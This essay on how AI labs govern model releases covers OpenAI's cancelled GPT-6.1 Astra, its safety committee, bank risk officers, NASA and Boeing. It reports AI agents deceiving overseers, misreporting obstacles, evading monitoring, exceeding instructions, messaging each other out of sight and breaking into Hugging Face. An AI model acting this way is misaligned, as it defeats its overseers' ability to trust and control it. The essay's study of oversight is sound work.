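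NPR called this a delay, while Zeff wrote that OpenAI had scrapped the release. Zeff's word fits better, because OpenAI moved on to later models. But Jackson reports that OpenAI intended to keep using the same base model, the large network that further training turns into a finished product, for future versions of GPT-6. A smaller related model, GPT-6.1 Terra, appears to have been ready within a month, based on OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), dated 26 October.

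OpenAI released the successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, the date of the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). Customers therefore got a new flagship about seven weeks after the cancellation, and perhaps a month after the planned launch.

It is less clear how much safer the successor is. According to the OpenAI highlights that Mowshowitz (2026) reviews in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model scored about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of its behaviour, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. That resembles one of the two faults that stopped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The new model was also better at evading some of the monitoring. The highlights compare it with GPT-6 Astra and not with the cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, so they do not show how much of the fault OpenAI removed. OpenAI may have removed most of it, or it may have accepted in November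 a milder form of the fault it had rejected in September.

| Case | Who objected | Who decided | Rule | Delay | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bard, 2023 | Two reviewers | Senior leaders at Google | Internal review, advice only | None known | Limited launch with warnings |
| GPT-4 in India, 2022 | Nobody beforehand | Microsoft | Joint board's approval, which Microsoft skipped | None | Nothing known |
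| GPT-4 Turbo, 2023 | Murati questioned the exemption | Unclear | Joint board's approval, in dispute | None known | Nothing known |
| GPT-4o, 2024 | Testers complained of the rush | OpenAI's leaders | First Preparedness Framework | None | OpenAI said it would rethink its testing |
| GPT-4o update, 2025 | Some expert testers | OpenAI | Advice only | None; withdrawn within days | Concerns about behaviour can block a launch |
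| Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | Nobody named | Anthropic | None required it | About two months | Safer version in June |
| Astra, 2026 | Nobody named | OpenAI | Critical threshold | Several weeks | Stronger refusals, monitoring and limits on access |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | Researchers | OpenAI | None cited | Never released; successor after seven weeks | Unclear |

### Authority or agreement

Safety staff did better in 2026 than in 2023 or 2024. They may have gained authority, or executives may have come to agree with them. Outsiders can't easily tell which, because a veto visibly changes the outcome only when the person in charge wants to go ahead with the release.

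By late September, OpenAI's executives had strong reasons to be cautious and hardly needed a safety team to explain why they shouldn't launch a deceptive model. The company's models had broken into Hugging Face in July. The week before it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI had disclosed more cases of agents exceeding their instructions, including by accessing government websites without authorisation, and had paused training of its most advanced models. Altman was publicly calling for the industry to slow down. NPR noted that the news of the cancellation came the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump at the White House.

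Cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra was also a fairly small loss for OpenAI. Gangwar (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month, and GPT-6 Sol and Luna only the week before. Customers lost an upgrade but still had a very capable model. By contrast, cancelling GPT-4o in May 2024 would have left OpenAI with nothing comparable to show.

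But the cancellation did have a downside for OpenAI. Jackson points out that it came just before the company's annual conference for software developers, and that some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models. Jackson also expected people to dismiss the decision as a publicity stunt to make the technology sound powerful. There is good reason to doubt that because, as Jackson notes, investors had been reacting badly to talk of unsafe models. And executives who already agree in general that the industry should slow down don't always agree to hold back a product due next month. The researchers still had to find the fault, report it and persuade people who had a launch planned.

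The Astra slowdown is better evidence for the value of a rule than for the authority of a safety team. OpenAI had written the Critical threshold into its framework long before the breach, when nobody knew which model would reach it or how inconvenient that would be. In August its staff only had to show that they couldn't rule out Critical abilities, without having to argue from scratch that a model with those abilities called for a slowdown.

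Even so, OpenAI's leaders decided when the safeguards had become sufficient, so the safety staff had hardly won control of the company's releases that autumn. The leaders decided that the loss of monitorability did not have to delay Astra. Weeks later, the three safety researchers they had just dismissed publicly urged them not to make the models any harder to monitor.

No lab has a publicly known case in which the chief executive wanted to launch, the safety team refused, and the launch did not happen. Such a case would settle the question. Secrecy may partly explain why none is known, since a company has little reason to announce that its staff overruled its chief executive. Failed objections are also easier to notice than successful ones, because a tester who loses the argument may resign and speak publicly.

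Agreement still has value. Advice is supposed to persuade people, and the researchers who tested GPT-6.1 Astra did that, while the employees who had warned about monitoring earlier in the year did not. But persuasion depends on the listener. The same evidence might have failed to persuade in May 2024, when a launch party was arranged and there had been no recent disaster, and it might fail to persuade once the memory of the breach has faded. Jackson goes further and argues that no private company should make these decisions, because OpenAI's rivals have every reason to launch while it waits.

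### Where the safety team sits

Jain had become head of safety systems, at first on an interim basis, in a reorganisation earlier in 2026. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* describes the change, based on reporting by *Wired*. Johannes Heidecke, who had run safety systems since 2024, was leaving, and OpenAI's safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, whose title became vice-president of research and safety. It was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research leader.

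Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that this would give safety "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. An earlier role has clear advantages, because a team that sees a model only at the end can approve or reject it but can't do much to improve it. OpenAI attributes Astra's better behaviour to changes throughout its training, from the choice of data to the way it graded the model's answers. Safety staff can make such changes only if they work with the researchers who train the model. Safety staff who do so are also more likely to hear early that something odd has happened.

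Critics of the reorganisation say that a safety team inside research has less independence and less power to delay a product. A research leader wants to finish and ship models, and one who also answers for safety can settle a disagreement between research and safety without anyone higher up learning of it. Glaese could honestly judge a fault to be minor and still be influenced by a launch date.

OpenAI's history adds to the suspicion. In 2023 it created a Superalignment team to work on controlling AI far more capable than people, and promised it a fifth of the company's computing power. It dissolved the team in May 2024, after both leaders had left. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI closed its AGI Readiness team that October and its Mission Alignment team in February 2026, after 16 months. These closures are some evidence of OpenAI's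 priorities, but weaker evidence of how it controls releases, because the teams mostly worked on longer-term problems while Heidecke's group tested models for dangerous abilities.

The cases don't clearly support either side. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra after it had moved safety under research, so its staff could still stop a launch under the new structure, at least when their superiors were receptive. Google's reviewers worked in a separate group from the engineers who built Bard, but this helped little once their own director disagreed with them, and their advice changed before it reached the people who decided.

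The effect of a tester's objection therefore depends largely on whether it can get past the tester's own managers. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group is supposed to review the evidence whatever Glaese thinks of it. This gives an objection a second route upwards, though leadership can bypass it.

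## What do banks and NASA show about officers who can say no?

An officer whose job is to resist risky decisions seems to help when that person has standing in the organisation and can take objections past the people who profit from the risk. Appointing one only because the law requires it seems to help much less. The best evidence comes from banks, which employ chief risk officers to restrain their traders and lenders and publish enough about their losses for economists to compare one bank with another.

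A trader can earn a bonus this year on a position that ruins the bank three years later, so someone with less to gain from the trade needs to judge it. Labs have safety teams for much the same reason.

### Strong risk officers in the financial crisis

*Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2012) studied 72 listed American banks that together held 78% of the US banking system's assets. It scored the strength of each bank's risk management for every year from 1994 to 2009, using the banks' annual reports and other filings.

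Four parts of the score measure whether the bank had a chief risk officer, whether that person was an executive officer, whether they were among the five highest-paid executives, and how their pay compared with the chief executive's. The other two measure whether any independent director on the board's risk committee had worked in finance, and whether the committee met more often than the average bank's. Ellul and Yerramilli combined the six using principal component analysis, a statistical method that gives most weight to items that tend to rise and fall together.

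Pay is a rough guide to how much an executive matters inside a company. In 1994, 40% of the banks had a chief risk officer, and by 2008 all of them did. But in 2009 the officer was among the five highest-paid executives at fewer than half of the banks.

Banks that scored well in 2005 and 2006 did better in the 2007–08 crisis. Ellul and Yerramilli mainly looked at tail risk, which they measured as a bank's average share-price fall on the worst 5% of trading days in a year. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with 10.6% lower tail risk and an 89% higher return on assets. The second figure is so large partly because banks earned so little in those years, and Ellul and Yerramilli urge caution about both.

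Over the whole period from 1995 to 2010, the same difference in score was associated with 5.4% to 13.2% lower tail risk, depending on the method. The average bank's shares fell 4.7% on its worst days, so this corresponds to a fall of about 4.1% to 4.4%, a useful but modest reduction. Banks with higher scores also had higher returns on assets, and outside the crisis their shares did neither better nor worse than others', so there is little sign that strong risk officers blocked a lot of good business.

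A cautious bank might both hire a strong risk officer and avoid risky loans, without the officer causing the lower risk. To account for this, Ellul and Yerramilli compared each bank with itself over time, which removes any permanent difference in caution. They also ran a test based on the period after the Russian financial crisis of 1998, when many banks strengthened their risk controls. A bank's own score can be partly predicted from how much other banks of similar size strengthened their controls, which should not otherwise affect that bank's losses in an American housing crisis a decade later. The link with lower risk held in both tests.

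The second test depends on an assumption that could be wrong, since banks of similar size also face similar regulators and markets. Ellul and Yerramilli conclude only that changes in banks' appetite for risk can't explain the whole result. They also couldn't show which part of the index matters most. When they compared each bank with itself over time, neither the officer's relative pay nor the quality of the board committee predicted lower tail risk on its own.

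### Reporting to the board or to the chief executive

An officer who reports to the chief executive has to persuade that same person to accept objections to their own plans. In *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012) tested whether the reporting line matters. They recorded who the risk officer reported to at 85 American banks in 2006, then followed the banks' shares from July 2007 to December 2008, when the shares lost 26% on average.

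After allowing for size, capital and other features, banks whose risk officer reported to the board did 24 to 33 percentage points better than the rest, while those whose risk officer reported to the chief executive did 28 to 37 points worse.

These differences are huge, but the officer reported to the board at only seven banks and to the chief executive at only six, so one or two unusual banks could have changed the result a lot. The crash can't have caused reporting lines that already existed in 2006. But a board that insists on hearing from its risk officer may be careful in other ways too, and Aebi and colleagues acknowledge that they had no valid statistical way to rule out that explanation.

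Formal positions mattered less. Banks with the risk officer on the executive board did no better than others. Banks with a dedicated risk committee did worse unless the committee met often, and Aebi and colleagues estimate that it took six or seven meetings a year just to match banks with no committee. Directors with a background in finance did not help either, although Ellul and Yerramilli count such experience on the risk committee as a strength.

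OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which answers to the company's leadership, is in the weaker position. A sample of thirteen banks is limited evidence for redesigning a lab, but the result is what one would expect from the incentives.

### When the law requires a risk officer

After the crisis, Congress made many banks adopt what the safer ones had already chosen. The Dodd–Frank Act of 2010 required listed banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a risk committee on the board, and those with at least $50 billion to also have a chief risk officer. This created a better test, because some banks now had to appoint people they had not wanted.

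In *Impact of risk oversight functions on bank risk*, Balasubramanyan, Daniel and Haubrich found no evidence that the new committees and officers reduced risk. They compared banks that the law forced to change with banks that already complied, and banks just above the $10 billion threshold with banks just below it. *What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions* (2023), their summary for a Columbia Law School blog, covers 120 versions of the analysis. Risk fell significantly in 3% of them, roughly what chance might produce, and rose significantly in 14%. There were too few banks near the $50 billion threshold to test the risk-officer rule in the same way.

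*Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?* (Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues, 2026) also found no fall in risk at banks that the law forced to set up a risk committee. Banks that set one up voluntarily had lower risk on some measures, especially if the members had more expertise in risk. Committee chairs interviewed for the paper described active monitoring, but said they spent about half their meeting time on regulatory matters.

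Compulsory rules may sometimes work. Chronopoulos, Wilson and Yilmaz (2022), in *Regulatory Burden and Bank Risk*, found that large banks took more risk after a 2018 law relieved them of some requirements. But that law changed many rules at once, so its effects are weak evidence about risk officers in particular. The most likely explanation for the mixed results is that a law can make a bank appoint a risk officer but can't easily make its executives listen to them.

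### Credit Suisse and Archegos

Credit Suisse lost $5.5 billion on one client, Archegos, a private firm that invested the fortune of the financier Bill Hwang. The bank financed Archegos's large bets on a few companies' shares, and Archegos posted collateral, called margin, to cover possible losses. Credit Suisse had risk officers, limits and committees, and its staff could see the danger for months before the loss.

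In 2019 Archegos asked Credit Suisse for easier terms, arguing that a rival bank offered them. Credit Suisse cut the standard margin on one large class of trades from an average of about 20% to 7.5%. Its *Report on Archegos Capital Management* (2021), the result of an investigation for a special committee of directors, describes two limits the bank had in place. One was on its potential exposure, an estimate of what it could lose if Archegos defaulted, and the other was on its losses in a simulated market fall.

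| When | What the risk measures showed | What the bank did |
|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | Potential exposure more than ten times its $20 million limit | Risk staff asked the business side if it was comfortable, and it said yes |
| August 2020 | Potential exposure of nearly $530 million, and simulated losses about three and a half times their limit | Risk staff agreed to simulate a "Bad Week" instead of a severe crash |
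| September 2020 | Simulated losses still nearly twice the limit | A new oversight committee discussed Archegos but set no deadline |
| Early 2021 | Risk staff lowered Archegos's credit rating | The bank raised both limits |
| 8 March 2021 | Positions of $20 billion, against $5 billion for the next-largest client | The committee asked for stricter margin terms within weeks |
| 11–19 March 2021 | Archegos had still not agreed to the terms | The bank paid Archegos $2.4 billion of excess margin, with risk staff's approval |

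Archegos defaulted on 26 March. The chief risk officer of the whole group recalled first hearing of the problem two days earlier.

Several people had objected. An analyst warned a supervisor that the business side's own risk team was understaffed and led by a former salesperson who had handled the Archegos account. In February 2021 the independent risk staff suggested demanding another $1 billion in margin from Archegos. The business side replied that this was "pretty much asking them to move their business", and the bank settled for $500 million.

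The risk staff had some excuse for doubting their figures, because the bank had changed how it calculated potential exposure in January 2020. Archegos had probably also deceived the bank about its position. But the simulated losses also indicated a high risk, and the bank had the right to demand more margin.

The limits failed because Credit Suisse didn't have to act when Archegos broke them. Staff could grant more time, choose a milder test or raise the limit, and each concession must have looked small beside the cost of losing a client. OpenAI's "Critical" threshold had more force in August 2026 because it came with a duty to halt development. Credit Suisse imposed consequences only afterwards. Bloomberg's *Credit Suisse claws back pay as it faults staff for Archegos* reported that the bank removed nine executives, punished 23 people in all and recovered about $70 million in pay.

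### Silicon Valley Bank's empty post

Silicon Valley Bank had no chief risk officer for much of 2022. Laura Izurieta stopped serving in the role in April and left the bank in October, and Kim Olson took over in December, according to Bloomberg Law's *SVB’s Lack of Risk Officer Emerges as Focus for Fed, Lawyers* (2023). The bank failed the following March, after rising interest rates had reduced the value of its bonds and depositors rushed to withdraw their money.

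The bank had bought most of those bonds before the vacancy began, so the vacancy doesn't explain most of the purchases. A risk officer in 2022 could still have pressed the bank to protect itself against further interest-rate rises. They might also have objected in April of that year, when the bank responded to a breach of its interest-rate risk limit by changing its assumptions about how long depositors would keep their money there. This lowered the measured risk without changing the real risk, much as the "Bad Week" test had done at Credit Suisse.

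The Federal Reserve (2023) blamed Silicon Valley Bank's failure on directors and managers who did not manage their risks. It also criticised its own supervisors for not fully appreciating the bank's weaknesses and not doing enough about those they found. These findings may not be final, because the Federal Reserve has hired an outside party to examine the failure again, according to the Texas Bankers Association's *Independent review of Silicon Valley Bank failure to be conducted* (2026).

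### Columbia and the "no-go" of 2006

In 2006 two senior officers at NASA formally opposed a shuttle launch, were overruled, and accepted the decision. Their authority owed much to the loss of the shuttle Columbia three years earlier. During its launch in January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank and struck the left wing. Engineers tried repeatedly to get photographs of the damage, but managers did not pursue the requests. Foam had come off in more than 80% of the launches for which NASA had usable pictures, and all of those shuttles had survived. On 1 February hot gas entered the wing as Columbia returned to Earth, and the shuttle broke up, killing all seven people on board.

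The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that NASA's safety staff had attended the relevant meetings but had been largely passive. They were also funded by the programmes they were supposed to check. The board called for an independent technical authority that would set the shuttle's technical requirements, have the sole power to waive them, and independently verify that each shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. Engineers would then be less likely to be asked to prove that a launch was unsafe, as Challenger's engineers had been.

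NASA had a version of this system by June 2006, when its managers met to decide whether to launch the shuttle Discovery on mission STS-121. Christopher Scolese, the chief engineer, and Bryan O'Connor, the head of safety, both recorded "no-go". They were worried about the ice-frost ramps, pieces of foam covering brackets on the fuel tank, and wanted NASA to redesign them before flying. NASA had rated catastrophic damage from this foam as probable over the remaining life of the shuttle programme.

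Michael Griffin, NASA's administrator, overrode them. He agreed that foam might come off and damage the shuttle, but he did not think it would kill the crew. Since Columbia, NASA had given astronauts the equipment to inspect the heat shield in orbit. If they found serious damage, they could wait on the International Space Station for another shuttle to collect them.

Griffin also thought a delay would bring its own dangers. NASA planned to retire the shuttles in 2010, so waiting would squeeze the remaining flights into less time and put more pressure on the staff. Engineers had just removed two larger foam ramps from the tank, and managers wanted to see how that change worked before making another.

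Scolese and O'Connor accepted the decision because their objection was about losing the shuttle, and they agreed that the crew could get home. Griffin had heard their objection in full and answered it before the launch. There was also a plan in case they were right. Griffin publicly took responsibility, saying he would move to shut down the programme if NASA lost another shuttle.

Griffin's reasoning had weaknesses. A rescue shuttle would have launched with the same kind of ramps, and an inspection might have missed some damage. Both officers also worked for him, so their acceptance of his decision is not independent proof that he was right. But they had put their disagreement on record and explained it publicly, which people who feel intimidated seldom do.

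Discovery landed safely on 17 July, but that is only weak evidence of who was right, because both sides thought a safe landing was the most likely outcome. Suppose Griffin had put the chance of losing the shuttle at 1 in 100 and his critics had put it at 1 in 20. A safe landing would have been 99% likely if Griffin was right and 95% likely if they were. Someone who initially considered the two estimates equally plausible should have been only 51% confident in Griffin's after the landing. For two decades before the Columbia accident, NASA had treated safe landings as evidence that foam was harmless.

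### What carries over to AI labs

The banks' experience suggests that a lab's safety officer, whatever their powers, needs a way to reach the board without going through the chief executive. Commercial pressure also works in much the same way in both industries. A lab whose customers can switch to a rival's model within a day has reason to fear losing them, much as bankers feared that Archegos would take its business elsewhere.

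But labs have much less data for estimating risk. Banks have long records of defaults and market losses, which a risk officer can use to estimate the risk of a loan. NASA had flown the shuttle 114 times before STS-121, and its leaders still disagreed about the danger. A lab has few past accidents to guide its judgment of a model that nobody has used before, and OpenAI badly underestimated the model that broke into Hugging Face. A lab's safety officer will therefore often have to object without a reliable estimate, which makes the objection easier to dismiss.

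The bank studies are still relevant despite this difference. The housing crash was also unlike anything in most banks' recent experience, yet banks with stronger risk management did better. Credit Suisse had plenty of figures but ignored them.

Banks also have government examiners, who can inspect their books and order changes. Labs have no close equivalent, so a weak safety officer at a lab has less outside support. Examiners can be slow too, as they were before Silicon Valley Bank failed.

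A bank can reduce a risk gradually, by selling part of a position or asking for more margin. A lab can do something similar by starting with a limited release, and it can often withdraw a model afterwards, as OpenAI did with the flattering version of GPT-4o. But if a model can do irreversible harm within hours, withdrawing it is a much poorer fallback than the one Discovery's crew had.

Labs also impose more of the risk on people who never agreed to it. A bank's shareholders choose to invest, although taxpayers sometimes share the losses. Discovery's astronauts knew about the foam and chose to fly. A dangerous model could harm people who have never heard of the lab, so overriding a lab's safety officer needs a stronger justification, even if the officer is willing to accept the override.

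## Can a board stop a release, and has one done so?

A board can stop a release, and a committee of OpenAI's board has formally asked for a delay at least twice. The public doesn't know which models the committee held back, for how long or why. No AI lab's board is publicly known to have blocked a launch that the chief executive was determined to make.

Directors have more legal authority than anyone else at a lab. They appoint the chief executive and can dismiss him or her. They can reserve decisions for themselves, such as whether to release any model above a given level of danger, and demand the documents they need to make those decisions. If the chief executive rejects a safety officer's argument, the board can still accept it.

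But most directors have other jobs and know little about a model beyond what the company tells them. Few have their own staff to check that information. OpenAI launched at least four models between early September and mid-November 2026. All of those launches could have fallen between two meetings of a board that meets every three months.

### What OpenAI's directors did not know

In 2023 the board of OpenAI's nonprofit controlled the company and did not answer to its investors, but it struggled to find out what the company was doing. Directors had learned of the GPT-4 test in India from an employee in a hallway. Helen Toner, then a director, said in a 2024 podcast interview that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. She also said that Sam Altman had not told the board he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invested in other companies, and that he had repeatedly given it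 inaccurate information about OpenAI's few formal safety processes.

The story about ChatGPT is less damning than it sounds, because OpenAI expected little of the product and had offered similar models to developers for months. Inaccurate information about safety processes is more serious, since directors can't insist on a check if they don't know the company skipped it.

Much of what the directors did learn came from private conversations. Ilya Sutskever, then a director and the chief scientist, testified in 2025 that he had written a 52-page memo about Altman's conduct for the independent directors, and that much of his evidence came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Toner said in a deposition that Murati did not want to explain to her team how her conversations had contributed to Altman's removal. Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize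 that she was the wind", according to Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week*. A board that relies on private conversations hears only from people willing to talk, and it may be unable to justify its decision later without exposing those people.

Tasha McCauley, another former director, testified that doubts had grown about whether the board was meaningfully overseeing the business, The Mendocino Voice reported. Altman disputes that he misled anyone, and testified that there had been "misunderstandings and a breakdown of trust" but that he was not trying to deceive the board, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Both were testifying in *Musk v. Altman*. The jury found for OpenAI, and Elon Musk said he would appeal, KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reported.

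### Dismissing the chief executive

Four of the six directors voted to remove Altman in November 2023, but the staff's threat to resign brought him back within days.

The directors were probably entitled to dismiss Altman. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified that a board may dismiss a chief executive who is not advancing a nonprofit's mission. Musk's lawyers asked him to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. Schizer said a board could not accept such conduct, according to the Piedmont Exedra. He testified for Musk, and his answer depended on facts that OpenAI disputed.

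The next board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review Altman's dismissal. In March 2024, the firm found that the directors had acted within their discretion but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. It attributed the dismissal to a loss of trust, not to concerns about product safety.

The directors had the right to dismiss Altman but could not keep him out, because they had neither a successor the staff would follow nor an explanation the staff would accept. Dismissal is also a poor way to deal with one doubtful model because it puts the whole company at risk. Directors are therefore likely to save it for a crisis and let smaller problems pass. Delaying a release is far less risky, and a board can do it more than once.

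### The Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI set up its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) in May 2024, with Altman as a member. He left that September, and Zico Kolter, head of the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. O'Brien (2025), in *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel*, reported that the four-member committee could ask OpenAI to delay a model's release until particular protections were in place. Kolter told O'Brien that the committee also considered effects on users' mental health, which OpenAI's Preparedness Framework mostly leaves out.

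The committee became more important in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The attorneys general of California and Delaware could have opposed the change, so OpenAI made promises to win their consent. In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, wrote that the concessions would ensure "safety will be prioritized".

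Not For Private Gain, a report by critics of OpenAI's restructuring, counts 20 concessions. On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The nonprofit appoints those directors and can remove them. The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) oversees safety in developing and deploying models, and it can require stronger protections or halt a release. The committee's chair cannot sit on the company's board but can attend all board meetings.

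Kolter said these agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had. They still made a difference, because OpenAI could previously have weakened the committee whenever it liked and had now made promises about the committee to two state governments.

### The two delays

In November 2025 Kolter declined to tell O'Brien whether the committee had ever halted or changed a release, because its proceedings were confidential. On 12 May 2026 he testified in court that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models," according to the trial transcript, which Not For Private Gain quotes. He added that the committee had often asked for more data before its final review, that these requests had also delayed models, and that nobody had pushed back.

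This is the best available evidence that a board has affected an AI lab's releases. Each formal request worked as a hold, and in practice the requests for data did too. OpenAI's leaders can launch a model without waiting for evidence the Safety Advisory Group has requested, but they apparently waited for the SSC, presumably because it could have halted the release.

Kolter was under oath, but he was describing his own committee. He didn't identify the models or explain what the committee had found. A delay could mean two days for a missing test or two months for a redesign. The lack of resistance is also hard to interpret. OpenAI's leaders may respect the committee's authority, or the committee may have asked only for things they were willing to give.

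Boards may intervene more often than outsiders realise. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested in August that the Astra slowdown might be the first public example of a leading lab slowing a model because of its hacking abilities. The committee had obtained its two delays at least three months earlier, for reasons nobody has published. The public learned of those delays only because Musk had sued.

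### What the committee can find out

The committee's record before the Hugging Face breach is much harder to assess. OpenAI's staff noticed in May 2026 that agents were using an improvised message board, and on 27 June responders advised that there was no need to stop the test. OpenAI has not said whether anyone told the committee, though it had the committee oversee the investigation afterwards.

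Not For Private Gain doubts that the committee has the staff to do its job. The nonprofit made its first full-time hires only in March 2026, mostly to give away money, and the critics found no sign that any of its employees oversaw the company. The company must lend employees and resources to the nonprofit for free, but those employees would be checking the decisions of executives who control their careers.

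Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, made the critics more suspicious when he testified that the company "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about safety research, so the remark may be weak evidence of how he sees the committee.

The two boards also have almost the same members. Until September 2026, Kolter was the only one of the nonprofit's ten directors not on the company's board. By the critics' count, six of the ten had business ties to OpenAI or its market. Taylor, for example, runs a company that builds chatbots on OpenAI's models, and two directors who joined in July run banks that are OpenAI customers.

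One argument for shared directors is that they see the company's plans early, while a nonprofit board made up entirely of outsiders might know as little as the 2023 board did. OpenAI's charter also requires them to put the mission first when they decide on safety as directors of the company. But directors who have discussed how a two-month delay would affect sales will still have that in mind when they consider safety.

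OpenAI partly addressed these criticisms on 9 September 2026, when Paul Christiano joined the SSC and the board of the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation. He can observe the company's board but has no vote there. Christiano led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, from 2017 to 2021, and later worked on testing advanced models for the US government. He is keeping his government post but will take no part there in model evaluations or anything involving OpenAI. The foundation said its governance was stronger with people "prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions".

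The *OpenAI Report Card* noted that the agreements had required a second director who served only the nonprofit, and that OpenAI appointed Christiano about six weeks before the deadline. It called this the bare minimum and suggested it was a publicity move, since only two of the 11 directors now sit outside the company's board. OpenAI's motives matter less than Christiano's knowledge. He can read a technical report on a model and notice which test is missing, which few directors of any company could do. But he is still one more part-time member, and he can only review the reports he is sent.

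OpenAI has since begun to place outside assessors inside the company, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. If the assessors report to the committee, they could give it a second source of information. OpenAI must also publish a yearly report on its progress towards its mission. It had published none by September 2026, and the first was due around the end of October. That report would be a natural place to disclose how often the committee has delayed a model, and Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to do so.

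On 16 November, before the critics got their answers, Bonta sued both the company and the nonprofit over the breach (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but that it refused to give him details. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the suit seemed to single out one company for a problem every major lab has identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published and to its stronger safeguards.

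No court has ruled on these allegations. If the figure of 80 is right, a good test of the SSC is how many of those incidents it heard about, and how soon. If it heard about most of them before July, it let the testing continue, but if it heard about only a few, it could not have done its job, whatever its powers.

### Boeing, Blue Bell and the duty to find out

Delaware law, which applies to OpenAI and Anthropic because both are incorporated there, requires directors to try in good faith to set up a system that brings serious problems to their attention, and to respond to what they learn from it. Not knowing about a danger is therefore not always a defense. The rule dates from the 1996 *Caremark* case and is hard to enforce, because shareholders must show that directors acted in bad faith and not just carelessly.

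Delaware's Supreme Court strengthened the rule in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019). Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker, had sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. According to the shareholders who sued, tests had found the bacteria in Blue Bell's plants in the years before the outbreak, and managers knew. Yet the board's minutes gave no sign that anyone had told the directors. The board had no committee on food safety, no regular time to discuss it and no rule about what managers had to report. The court held that the case could proceed, because food safety was "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream.

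Two years later a Delaware judge, Morgan Zurn, applied the same reasoning to Boeing. Two of its 737 MAX airliners had crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software had pushed the nose down repeatedly because of a faulty reading from a single sensor.

Zurn's ruling describes a board that discussed production schedules and costs in detail and left safety to the managers. No committee was responsible for aircraft safety, and managers did not have to report on it regularly. Employees' safety complaints went to managers but did not reach the board. After the first crash, the directors waited nearly four weeks to hold a call about it, and attendance was optional. They kept the plane flying, largely because the chief executive assured them it was safe. After the ruling, the directors settled the case for $237.5 million, which their insurers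 paid, and Boeing agreed to add a director with aviation safety experience.

Neither case went to trial. Before trial, the judges had to assume that the shareholders' allegations were true, although the allegations drew on the companies' own records.

OpenAI is better placed than Boeing was, since it has a safety committee with an expert chair and a final review before releases. But many of its worst problems in 2026 arose during testing, long before any final review. If managers decide which of those problems to pass on, the committee depends on their judgment just as Boeing's directors did. A quarterly report might also come too late, since only two months passed between the agents' first notes to one another, on 12 May, and the attack on Hugging Face. A lab's regular route to its directors would have to include a rule that certain events, such as an agent escaping its test environment,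 go to the committee within days, whether or not managers think them important.

The duty of oversight gives the public limited protection. Shareholders enforce it, usually after the harm has happened and to recover the company's losses. It also does little to constrain what directors decide. Directors who hear about a danger, discuss it and lawfully approve the launch will rarely be liable, even if they turn out to be wrong.

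### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic tried to solve the problem of divided loyalties differently. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, created in 2023, elects a majority of the company's directors. The few trustees come from fields such as public policy and global development, and they may not directly own the company's shares. Christiano was one of the first trustees and left in 2024 to work for the US government.

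The trustees are more independent of the business than most of OpenAI's directors, but they have less direct control over releases. They elect directors, who can dismiss the chief executive. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide on releases together. If the trustees objected to an imminent launch, they could raise their objections with the directors they had elected. Their approval is required only when Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that other labs already pose the same risk.

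There is no public record of the Trust or the board stopping a release. Days before OpenAI announced its pause in August 2026, Anthropic insisted that its safety measures were solid enough that it did not need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). By 30 November, Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models. Neither the trustees nor the directors are publicly known to have influenced either decision.

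In October 2026, as part of its plan to sell shares to the public, Anthropic disclosed that its founders would hold 50.1% of the vote on most matters other than the Trust's choice of directors.

The founders' control of most shareholder votes protects Anthropic from investors who might want faster or slower releases. But Dario Amodei, the chief executive whose launches the board is supposed to check, is one of those founders. The Trust's majority on the board is the main counterweight to their votes, so it matters who can change the Trust.

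### Who can rewrite the rules

The Trust's powers have no end date, but when Anthropic created the Trust, it said that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change it without the trustees' consent. If that rule still applies after the sale of shares and the founders' votes count towards the supermajority, any change would need the support of both the founders and other shareholders.

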